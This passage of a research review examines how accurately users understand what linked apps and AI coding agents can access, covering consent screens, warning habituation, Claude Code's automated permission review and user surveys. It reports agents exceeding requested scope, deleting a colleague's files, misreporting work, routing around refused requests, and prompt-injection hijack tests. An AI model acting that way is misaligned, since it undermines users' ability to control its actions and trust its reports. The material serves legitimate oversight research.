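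Some of the 52 people may also have had a reasonable excuse. They could have linked their first app between the two surveys, or linked only a game and not thought it counted. The question's example was an app that schedules workouts using the user's calendar and contacts, but the most common permission on people's lists concerned their activity in Google Play Games.

In the second survey, participants first explored Google's page for one minute. The researchers then showed them up to three of their own linked apps (the newest, the oldest and one chosen at random) and asked about each. Of the 143 participants with linked apps, 33% saw at least one they couldn't recall authorising, and 49% had been unaware that at least one had permission to access their account data.

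These percentages partly reflect how many apps each person saw, since people who saw more apps had more chances to be surprised. If we count individual answers instead, participants did not recall authorising the app in 76 of 345 cases (22%) and had been unaware of its access in 116 (34%). So in at least 40 cases, someone remembered authorising an app but hadn't realised it could access their Google data, which forgetting can't explain. Participants were no better at recalling recent decisions than older ones. They recalled authorising 74% of the newest apps and 81% of the oldest, and the difference was not significant.

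The awareness question asked people what they had known before when the answer was already in front of them, a weakness that the first survey avoided. Balash and colleagues note that participants may have exaggerated their awareness to make a good impression, in which case the true share of unrecognised access would be higher. People could also answer "yes" if they knew that an app had some access but not what kind. One person was surprised to learn that Quora could see and download their contacts.

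As with the surprise scores for phone apps, this part of the study can't measure false alarms, because participants judged only apps that had access. Some of their comments help explain the misses. Several people had deleted an app from their phone and were annoyed to find it still on Google's list. After someone deletes an app, the company that made it still has the token.

### Concern and the wish to revoke

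Half of the people with linked apps were concerned about the access of at least one app they saw, and 43% wanted to remove at least one. Concern about any particular app was much less common, ranging from 22% to 28%.

People's concern did not match the amount of damage an app could do. They worried most about "See your personal info", which left 39% at least moderately concerned. For the other five most common permissions, including permission to change a person's mail, over 70% were only slightly concerned or not concerned at all. One explanation is that people who rated the mail permission had linked an app that handles mail and wanted it to have that access. Balash and colleagues also suggest that users transfer their trust in Google to the apps that connect to it. One participant reasoned that an app "must be okay since it partnered with Google", although no such partnership existed.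 Only 11 answers expressed this idea, so it may not be common.

Participants were much less likely to want to remove an app that was still useful to them. If they had used an app in the past month, the odds that they wanted to remove it were about a sixth as high, and the same was true if they found it beneficial.

Just over half of the people asked (52%) wanted to change which parts of their account at least one app could access, but Google's page only let them remove an app's access completely. Among all 214 participants, 89% wanted to be able to mark particular emails, contacts or events as off limits to apps. This preference is evidence of the access people intend to give, and it is far more specific than the scopes the providers offer.

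Seeing the list seems to have made people more willing to act. Before the study, 80% of participants with apps had rarely or never reviewed them. Afterwards, about half of all participants said they would change their settings, but Balash and colleagues did not check whether they did.

### Testing what people understand from the consent screen

People might fail to recognise an app's access because they never understood the consent screen, or because they understood it but later forgot. Li and colleagues tested understanding soon after people had seen a screen, as part of their evaluation of OAuthHub. OAuthHub runs on the user's phone or computer, collects data from a provider such as Google, and sends the app only the filtered data. In the Uber example, it would fetch the user's mail, pick out the flight confirmations and send Uber the dates.

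The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States through an online survey service and excluded four who failed an attention check. Each person considered three cases: Zoom linking to Google Calendar, Uber to Gmail, and the note-taking app Notability to Google Drive. In each case they saw either the ordinary consent screen or OAuthHub's, chosen at random, and then picked which of four options described the data the app could access. For Uber, the options were all of their emails, only emails with travel information, only flight information extracted from emails, and all emails received from Uber. The correct answer was all of their emails for the ordinary screen and only the extracted flight information for OAuthHub's.

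| App | Correct with ordinary screen | Correct with OAuthHub screen | Reduction in likely refusals with OAuthHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| Uber | 94% | 87% | 56% |
| Notability | 91% | 96% | 78% |

The last column shows the share of people who said they were somewhat or extremely unlikely to grant the permission. For Zoom, this fell from 42.5% with the ordinary screen to 12.0% with OAuthHub's.

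Comprehension was high with both screens and did not improve consistently with OAuthHub's. For Uber, it was seven percentage points lower with OAuthHub's screen, but with roughly 50 answers per screen, that is a difference of only three or four people. Willingness to grant access rose in all three cases.

The two screens also offered different amounts of access, so the rise can't be credited to a clearer display. People were deciding whether to share all their mail on the ordinary Uber screen, but only flight information on OAuthHub's. Most people in both groups understood what they would be sharing, so the simplest explanation is that they preferred to share less. Their comments support this. One participant did not think Uber needed all of their emails, some of which were confidential, but would have shared a separate folder of travel information.

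The display may still have had some effect. OAuthHub's version came with an explanation that it would process data on the user's device, and it let people preview the data. These features could have reassured people regardless of how much data the app received. Testing two more screens would separate the effect of the display from the effect of the amount of data. One would show full mailbox access in OAuthHub's detailed layout, and the other would show access to flight information only in Google's ordinary layout. A clearer display of full access might make people less willing to grant it.

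These scores are far better than those from the Android permission surveys, but the test was easier. Someone guessing would be right a quarter of the time, and each case had only one question, about what data the app could access. Uber's actual request also covers email settings, which none of the options mentioned. Participants were also paid to consider the screen, whereas one person in Balash and colleagues' survey said of a real one, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all."

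Together, the two studies suggest that most people can work out the main thing a consent screen allows if they look at it, but that many don't look or don't remember. The studies had different participants and apps, so comparing them can't show how much each problem contributes. The comparison does suggest that better wording on the screen won't be enough for people who linked an account months ago.

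### When the linked app is an agent

Uber's access to a mailbox is much wider than its feature needs, but its software does a fixed task, so most of the mail it can read is irrelevant to it. An AI agent's task changes with each request, so any part of its access may be useful at some point. The agent also reads messages from strangers, and text in those messages can influence what it does next. If it can send mail as well as read it, a mistake or a malicious message can cause it to send out private information.

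The correct answer is also harder to determine when a researcher asks users about an agent's access. Anthropic's Gmail connector for Claude is an example. In Google's list of Gmail scopes, every scope that lets an app manage drafts also lets it send mail. Before Anthropic enabled sending in Claude, O'Callaghan noted in *Claude Gmail integration*, a guide from a company that sells its own email assistant, that Google's consent screen already mentioned permission to send.

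| | Before Anthropic enabled sending | After |
|---|---|---|
| Google's consent screen mentions sending | Yes | Yes |
| Claude has a tool for sending | No | Yes |
| Claude asks before sending | Not applicable | By default, except in its automatic mode |

Suppose that, before Claude could send email, a user had said it couldn't send mail from their account. A researcher who checked this against Google's permissions would have marked it wrong, while one who tested Claude would have marked it right. Both methods are defensible, because Anthropic had permission to send mail but had given Claude no way to use it. The difference mattered later, because users who had linked their accounts earlier may already have granted all the permissions Anthropic needed to turn on sending. A study should therefore record separately which permissions have been granted, which tools the agent has, and when the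 agent asks for approval.

Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about what Claude can do in Gmail. The *Gmail* entry in Anthropic's connector directory lists tools for sending, replying, forwarding, moving messages to the trash and creating filters. Gmail applies filters to new mail as it arrives, so a filter Claude creates can keep affecting the mailbox after the conversation ends. Yet in a setup guide that was still online in December 2026, Anthropic describes the same connector as read-only and tells users that Claude can't create, send or modify emails. A careful user who relied on the guide would underestimate what Claude can do.

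OpenAI's ChatGPT has similarly broad access. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026), it requests permission to read, compose and send Gmail messages and to edit calendar events, but only to read contacts. Since August 2026, users have been able to connect several Google accounts and use them in the same conversation. Someone might understand each permission and still not realise that a question about their personal mail could bring in material from their work account.

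The Microsoft permissions listed in OpenAI's *Outlook email and calendar app for ChatGPT* also cover mailboxes that colleagues share with the user. ChatGPT can read those mailboxes and send messages from them if the user's Microsoft permissions and the workplace settings allow it.

Users can choose how often ChatGPT asks for approval, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions" for some apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that these settings don't change or revoke the access users have already granted through Google or another provider. A user who chooses "Always ask" could easily believe that ChatGPT now has less access, when it only has to ask before using it. A questionnaire should therefore ask both whether an agent can send mail and whether it can do so without asking.

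An agent may also use its access when the user isn't there. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* describes tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail message arrives, with optional conditions on the sender or subject. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. But a user who thinks ChatGPT reads mail only during a conversation would still be wrong about when it has access, even if they knew every permission it held.

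Some users never see a consent screen. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* notes that certain apps can use a connection that a workplace administrator has set up. Employees must form their beliefs about such a connection from other sources, such as the administrator, the app's description or ChatGPT's behaviour. Asking them whether they remember authorising it, as Balash and colleagues asked their participants, would not show how well they understand it.

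Revoking access also has less effect than users might expect. When a user disconnects a Google account, ChatGPT can no longer fetch data through that connection, but OpenAI warns that existing conversations and saved memories remain until the user deletes them separately. Information from an old email could therefore still appear in ChatGPT's answers after the app has disappeared from Google's list of connected apps.

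## Repeated warnings and approval prompts: from browsers to coding agents

Users see a consent screen once, when they link an account, but approval prompts appear repeatedly while an agent works, each describing something the agent is about to do. A user who reads them should in principle gradually learn what the agent can do, but a coding agent can produce dozens or even hundreds of prompts a day, and people may stop reading long before they have learned much. Researchers studied this problem in browsers and phones before coding agents existed, and found that some warnings work far better than others.

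### Browser warnings in everyday use

In 2013, many security researchers thought that people clicked through almost any warning. Their evidence came mostly from laboratory studies, many of which tested warnings that browser makers had since replaced. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed during ordinary browsing, mainly in May and June of that year, to people who shared usage data with the browser makers. Each warning replaced the page the person was trying to visit, and the person could leave or click through to the site.

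Malware warnings concerned sites that spread harmful software, and phishing warnings concerned sites that trick visitors into giving away passwords or other details. A certificate warning meant that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, which can happen when an attacker intercepts the connection, but also when the owner has misconfigured the site. The table gives the click-through rate, the share of warnings after which the user went on to the site.

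| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users turned back more often than they continued at every type of browser warning except Chrome's certificate warning. They continued past 11% to 25% of Chrome's malware warnings, depending on the week, and Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues put the average at about a fifth in *Your Reputation Precedes You*.

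Whether a click-through is a mistake depends on how often the warning is right. Google's list of malware and phishing sites contained so few errors that almost everyone who ignored those warnings was heading to a dangerous site. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, so clicking through could be sensible. Chrome's 70% click-through rate for certificate warnings may mean that its users were careless, that it warned them too often, or both.

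Part of the difference between the browsers comes from how the click-through rate counts repeat visits. Suppose someone comes across two badly configured sites, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. Firefox remembered accepted sites by default, so it would record one click-through in two warnings, or 50%. Chrome warned every time, so it would record nine in ten, or 90%, though the person behaved the same way. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, which removed warnings that people would probably have obeyed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

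Extra clicks seem to have deterred few people. Users needed two clicks to bypass Chrome's malware warning and one to bypass Firefox's, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often.

The records also contain some signs of habituation. Certificates from issuers the browser didn't trust caused 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Users clicked through 82% of these, and about half of the click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused only 18% of the warnings. Users clicked through 57% of these, and about half of the click-throughs came within 2.7 seconds. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so might surprise at the expired certificates, since those sites have usually worked before.

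Chrome's warning described the specific problem in its main text, while Firefox showed it only in a second dialog, where the type of error had little effect on what users did. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened the technical details. If an approval prompt for an agent puts the important part of a command behind a link, few users are likely to see it.

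Technical skill didn't seem to protect people either. Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled people may be more willing to take risks, though they inferred skill only from operating system and browser version. If they are right, people who supervise coding agents may be more willing to approve risky actions, because many of them are programmers.

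### Making people look at the key fact

A person who clicks through a warning may not have read it, or may have read it and accepted the risk. Browser records can't distinguish these two cases, but Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) could in *Your Attention Please*, because they asked people afterwards what they had agreed to.

They designed dialogs that drew attention to the one field people should base their decision on. One design only highlighted this field in yellow on black. Others also kept the risky button disabled for a few seconds, or until the person had moved the mouse across the field or typed out its contents. People could always cancel immediately.

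In the first experiment, 2,277 people on Mechanical Turk saw one of these dialogs while they thought they were reviewing online games. It looked like a Windows request to install a plug-in and listed the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". Among people who saw an ordinary dialog, almost as many installed the software from the impostor (61%) as from Microsoft (63%). Among those who had to type the publisher's name before installing, 32% installed it from the impostor and 60% from Microsoft. Typing the name evidently made people more selective, which is better than making them refuse everything.

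In the second experiment, a game asked 573 participants for permission to use either a website cookie or all files and folders on the computer, and they later tried to pick the requested permission from a list. The table combines the published counts for the five designs that held back the risky button.

| | Ordinary dialog | Five designs that held back the button |
|---|---|---|
| Granted access to a cookie | 47 of 82 (57%) | 59 of 167 (35%) |
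| Granted access to all files | 41 of 81 (51%) | 41 of 172 (24%) |
| Granted access to all files and couldn't identify it later | 34 of 41 (83%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

With the ordinary dialog, five in six of the people who gave a game access to every file on their computer could not say shortly afterwards that they had done so. This is close to a direct measure of unrecognised access, which an approval rate alone would not have shown. The other designs roughly halved that share, but they also discouraged people from granting the harmless permission, so part of their effect was to make agreeing more trouble. The groups were small. Only the typing design did significantly better than the ordinary dialog, and only when the researchers counted just the grants by people who couldn't identify the permission.

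These people were all seeing the designs for the first time. To test the effect of repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid 872 others to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first the key field showed only a count of the dialogs so far, and only the "Yes" button worked. About halfway through, the field changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

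Only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog did so the first time the instruction appeared. With yellow highlighting, which had worked surprisingly well on newcomers, the figure was 15%. With the designs that forced a delay or an action, it was between 44% and 74%, and typing was again the most effective. These dialogs had nothing to do with security, and the more irritating designs may have given people an extra reason to try the other button. Still, the large drop for highlighting is a reason to distrust any test that shows people a new prompt only once.

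Forcing users to pay attention to a prompt takes time. Moving the mouse across the field took a median of 37 seconds the first time, mainly because people had to learn how, and less than five seconds after practice. Few people would mind waiting five seconds before installing a program, but a developer who gets 200 prompts a day would spend about 17 minutes on them at five seconds each.

### Warnings that change their appearance

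Five minutes of rapid clicking does not closely resemble ordinary computer use. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer. They first showed computer warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner on five consecutive days, while a camera tracked their eyes. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest changed between viewings, for example by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by shaking as they appeared.

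People's eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 places on a warning on the first day, but only 7.4 on the fifth. Activity in brain areas that process images also fell as warnings repeated. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week, though more slowly for the warnings that changed.

People who pay less attention to a warning don't necessarily make worse decisions, since they may recognise it at a glance and respond correctly. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 102 students installed and ranked three apps from an unfamiliar app store every weekday for three weeks. The students used their own phones and saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on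 these rules before starting.

At the beginning, students in both groups rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% in the group whose warnings always looked the same and 76% in the group whose warnings changed. The students still cared about the permissions. In a final survey, they rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. Most likely, they had stopped reading the warnings closely enough to notice which kind they were approving.

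Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some may have concluded that the rules didn't matter. That could explain part of the decline in both groups, but it's less convincing as an explanation for the 21-point difference between them, because neither group faced consequences.

*The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, a more recent study, also found that warnings can interrupt a habit. In its laboratory experiments on mobile payments, anti-fraud warnings slowed people's responses, most of all when the risk was moderate. Slower responses suggest more thought, but they don't show that people made better decisions.

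### Approvals, plans and standing rules in Claude Code

Approval prompts were long the usual safeguard in Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing them by default with automated review, in which a model checks proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision and contains the most detailed public data on how people respond to an agent's prompts.

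Users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, published in March, reported 93%. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were acceptable, so these rates don't establish that users were careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of these plans. So they do say no when they have a reason to. Plans arrive at a natural pause, use ordinary language, and concern what the user wants to build, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts the work to show a single technical command. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than for safety reasons, so the 39% rejection rate can't serve as a target for permission prompts.

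Many users also avoided the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. Anthropic regards this as practically equivalent to allowing every shell command, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. These figures fit developers' complaints of prompt fatigue, though some of these users may have been in an isolated test environment where skipping the checks was reasonable.

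The Python rules seem a good place to look for access that users don't recognise. Someone who writes one may think it only lets the agent run the project's scripts, when it comes closer to letting the agent do anything the user's account can do. But an experienced programmer may understand this and accept it for convenience. Anthropic counted the rules but didn't ask users what they thought the rules allowed, so the 43% is an upper limit on the share of people who made this mistake with such a rule.

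### A dangerous command among the prompts

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of automated review on the same commands.

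The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and automated review blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements, and the rest of the comparison can be calculated from these figures.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

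The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that automated review let through. Adding their review to the automated one would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second check by people is useful when they notice things the machine misses, but these testers mostly missed the same commands.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of that command was random. The testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who approved things quickly from the start.

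Even if habituation caused the whole decline, it accounts for few of the failures. Had the testers kept blocking 17% of commands, as they did early in the session, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. The testers may have arrived with habits from other software, or may never have seen reading prompts as part of their job. Vance and colleagues' students, who had to learn which permissions to refuse, began at 87%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that people need to know what they are looking for.

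The testers probably did worse than people would on their own projects. They had no work to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Akhawe and Felt describe this problem in earlier studies of browser warnings. In one, 53% of participants clicked through a certificate warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a tired developer would be.

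The testers also had to judge commands in a project they didn't know, which took away the main advantage a human reviewer has. A project's owner knows which database is live, which branch belongs to a colleague and which folder has no backup. That knowledge matters more for a command that looks routine but has the wrong target than for one that is clearly dangerous.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and a company that wants to remove prompts has an interest in showing that they fail. The research company recorded the testers' decisions, which helps, but the choice of commands strongly affects both results. Software developer Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour and that automated review is better. Willison also points out that 11% of the commands still got through,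 and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Anthropic didn't publish how often the testers or automated review blocked safe commands in this test. As with misses and false alarms about access, the rate at which they blocked dangerous commands means little without that figure. In separate data from March, automated review wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff. If the testers refused about 3% of ordinary prompts, which is the share of prompts that real users refuse, they were paying some attention to the commands. If they refused close to 13.6%, as they did with dangerous commands, they were scarcely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

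The test also compared automated review only with Claude Code's existing prompts, whereas Yan's simulation included standing rules as well. The testers' 13.6% is close to the 14% of people who noticed the changed instruction in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' ordinary dialog. Forcing attention raised that figure to as much as 74%, so a prompt that made the user type the name of a folder before deleting it might do much better than the one Anthropic tested. Requiring this for every command would be intolerable, but it might be acceptable if automated review handled the routine ones.

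As in Yan's simulation, the approvals don't show what people believed the agent could do. Even a tester who blocked the command may have been surprised that Claude Code could run it at all. Asking testers after each session what they had just allowed would have helped, as it did with the people who gave a game access to all their files.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026, starting with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review contained harm of at least this severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

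These people were doing their own work, so the comparison is more realistic than the tester study in that respect. But it covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of manual and of automated sessions its systems flagged. If, hypothetically, they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automated ones, serious harm would occur in about six manual and seven automated sessions per 10,000, making automated review slightly worse. If they flagged both kinds equally often, automated review would be better by the factor of 2.6 that the published figures suggest.

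Users also chose their own mode at the time, so those who turned on automated review may have had different tasks or taken more precautions. In manual sessions, a person did not necessarily review every command, because many users had rules that let almost any command run without a prompt. Those broad rules do not apply under automated review. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing commands that a model checked with commands that nobody checked.

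### What automated review misses

According to Anthropic's March article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the reviewing model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent nor an attacker's text can get the model to approve an action by persuading it.

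The review has two stages. A quick first check sends anything suspicious to a slower second one, which reasons about the action before deciding. The second stage greatly reduces false blocks but lets some dangerous actions through.

| | Safe actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions in which Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee asked for, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The actions were collected because an employee refused them or someone flagged them later, so a person caught at least some of those that automated review would have missed. The collection couldn't include overreach that nobody noticed.

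In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the reviewing model treated this as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's saved history. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves each action by hand, automated review is "arguably a regression". The August comparison was with how people typically behave. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review risky changes to live systems.

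An outside test in November 2026 found a much higher miss rate. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code and two other agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a hidden list of what the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code proposed 24 actions outside these limits, and its automated review approved 13 of them (54%). The review also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions (37%). Its decisions were inconsistent: when the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 and then 16. OpenAI's Codex missed 93% of its own out-of-scope actions, and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80%.

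These rates differ sharply from the 89% that Anthropic's review caught in August, but the tests used very different actions. The August commands were clearly dangerous. In a typical violation in Yang and colleagues' test, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the agent deleted a colleague's. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a reviewer couldn't have known about those limits.

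The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-block rate from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the complete tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action outside those limits in 384 runs. The added sentences contained exactly the rules that defined a correct answer, so real instructions would probably help less. Using a more capable model as the reviewer didn't reliably reduce misses.

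This result matters more to the gap between belief and access than the miss rates do. Automated review compares an action with what the user has said about intended access. Users who don't realise that an agent can delete a colleague's files have no reason to mention those files, so the reviewer has no instruction to enforce. An attentive user could catch the same action in an approval prompt, because the user knows whose files they are.

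Automated review has done well against deliberate attacks, though the models themselves account for most of the resistance to planted instructions. In tests by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude Code with such instructions succeeded while review was on, but under 0.1% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks designed to get past it, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Willison doubts that any reviewer could stop an agent from installing a harmful package whose instructions look like an ordinary part of setting up a project, and would rather keep dangerous data and tools out of the agent's reach.

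### Learning about access when prompts disappear

Fewer people now see approval prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automated review is the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor, starting with version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on three paid plans.

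Replacing approval prompts with automated review could make unrecognised access more common, because someone who never sees a prompt to run a command may not find out that the agent can run it. The effect may be small if people were approving the prompts without reading them. Nobody has published a comparison of what users know about their agent's access with and without prompts. Users could learn more from block messages than from prompts, because block messages are rarer and concern actions that matter, but only if users see them. When automated review blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task. It goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

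Switching modes can also mislead users about which actions they will review. Automated review ignores a rule that allows every Python command but leaves it in the user's settings. If the user later switches to manual approval to watch the agent more closely, the rule takes effect again, and Python commands run without a prompt or a check by the reviewing model.

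## What users say and notice about their agents' reach

Asking people is the simplest way to find out what they believe about an agent's access. Several research groups did so in 2025 and 2026, using interviews, surveys, forum posts and supervised tasks. They learned a lot about what users think they understand, what worries them and what they would refuse. But they rarely knew what each person's agent could reach, so they mostly couldn't tell which beliefs were right.

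### How well software practitioners think they understand agents

Of the 115 software practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% claimed to understand their agents fully, yet 62.6% doubted that agents take the actions they report. At least 41 people must have given both answers, since 84 claimed full understanding and 72 had doubts.

These answers don't have to conflict. One respondent understood the technical set-up but still sometimes doubted the agent's account of its work. As an interviewee put it, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Agents do sometimes report work they haven't done, so doubt may reflect good understanding.

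The interviews, held between June and August 2026, give a better idea of what people meant by understanding. One practitioner said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Another knew the basics of machine learning but not what the coding software was doing in the background. A third couldn't tell what an agent's sub-agents (helpers it starts for parts of a task) were doing or what instructions they had.

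Most people learned about their agents by checking the agents' work. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes themselves and 67.0% looked at its logs or displayed reasoning. These checks can correct a false belief about access the agent has used, but they reveal much less about unused access. If an agent could open the mailbox but never does, there is no mailbox activity to review.

The interviewees were less confident than the survey respondents, and almost half called their understanding partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly, because the survey offered fixed answers and the interviews were open conversations. Having to explain an agent aloud may also have made some interviewees aware of gaps in their understanding that they would not have noticed when answering a survey.

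Even an honest rating can't measure the gap between believed and actual access. Suppose two people use the email agent from the worked example in the first section, which can do eight of the ten things on the list. One knows all eight, for a miss rate of zero, and the other misses four, for a miss rate of 50%. If both feel they fully understand the agent, they will give the same rating. The rating also can't show whether someone underestimates the agent's access, overestimates it or does some of each. Respondents may also have had different things in mind when they answered, such as code changes or how the model chooses its next step.

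### Attention to permission requests

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of their 115 respondents about permissions. The other eight had not noticed an agent asking for permission. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers consider an underestimate.

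These figures depend heavily on the question's wording. The answers above suggest that half of these practitioners are attentive, but elsewhere in the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, and only 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined. Anthropic has reported approval rates of over 90% for Claude Code, but these don't show which figure is more accurate, because users who read requests carefully may also approve nearly all of them.

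People's answers about what they would never allow are more informative. Of the 107 respondents, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information, and 56.1% of full administrator rights. These answers describe the access people intend agents to have, and they are unusually firm.

But an agent can access sensitive data without anyone approving a request. Someone could sincerely rule out access to credentials while running Claude Code in a folder that contains some, which it can read without asking. Salerno and colleagues didn't inspect anyone's machine, so they can't say how many of the 66 people who ruled out sensitive data were in this position.

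Refusing a request can also give users a false belief about what an agent can access. One interviewee was using OpenAI's Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and turned down several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Someone who refuses a command that reads a file may believe the file is now off limits, although the agent can still open it another way.

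Two other interviewees described agents that overreached within access the interviewees had knowingly granted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed others as well. The other gave an agent full permission and found extra files and an edited README, the file that introduces a project. Neither account is evidence that the user was wrong about what the agent could reach.

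In the survey, 57.9% of practitioners asked for lasting records of their agent's activity, and 45.8% wanted to see what it had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system that showed "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw".

### Access that users settle at installation

People who install OpenClaw on their own machines make many decisions about access before they give it any work. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts and comments from early 2026 in which people described using OpenClaw. A language model labelled what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent was involved and what the outcome was. Only 8.2% of the posts were mainly about what the agent could reach. Far more were about the underlying model, and cost also came up more often than access.

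When people did write about risk, they usually meant the access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from their own files. Ma and colleagues conclude that these users saw access as something they set during installation, before a task began.

This conclusion comes from a small part of the data. One researcher closely read 20 randomly chosen excerpts for each main theme, including 20 about the risks of access. Other users kept expanding the agent's access after installing it, including one who was arranging to give it a phone number and a debit card.

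A user who thinks access is fixed at installation may be right about the outer limits and still be surprised by what the agent does within them. Jin and colleagues give the example of someone who asks OpenClaw to summarise recent communications. The user may expect it to read a few messages, but it may read several channels, look up stored preferences, consult a connected account and save new information for later sessions. OpenClaw has settings that restrict tools and require approval, but these mainly help whoever configures it. They don't make it easy for an ordinary user to see what the agent read. A user who could name every connected channel would have a low miss rate but might still be badly wrong about what the agent does in this task.

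Users can also be wrong about who controls the agent. One of the posts warned that OpenClaw's default settings let anyone who found the machine's internet address take full control of it. If so, a user might know everything the agent can reach without realising that a stranger could use the same access.

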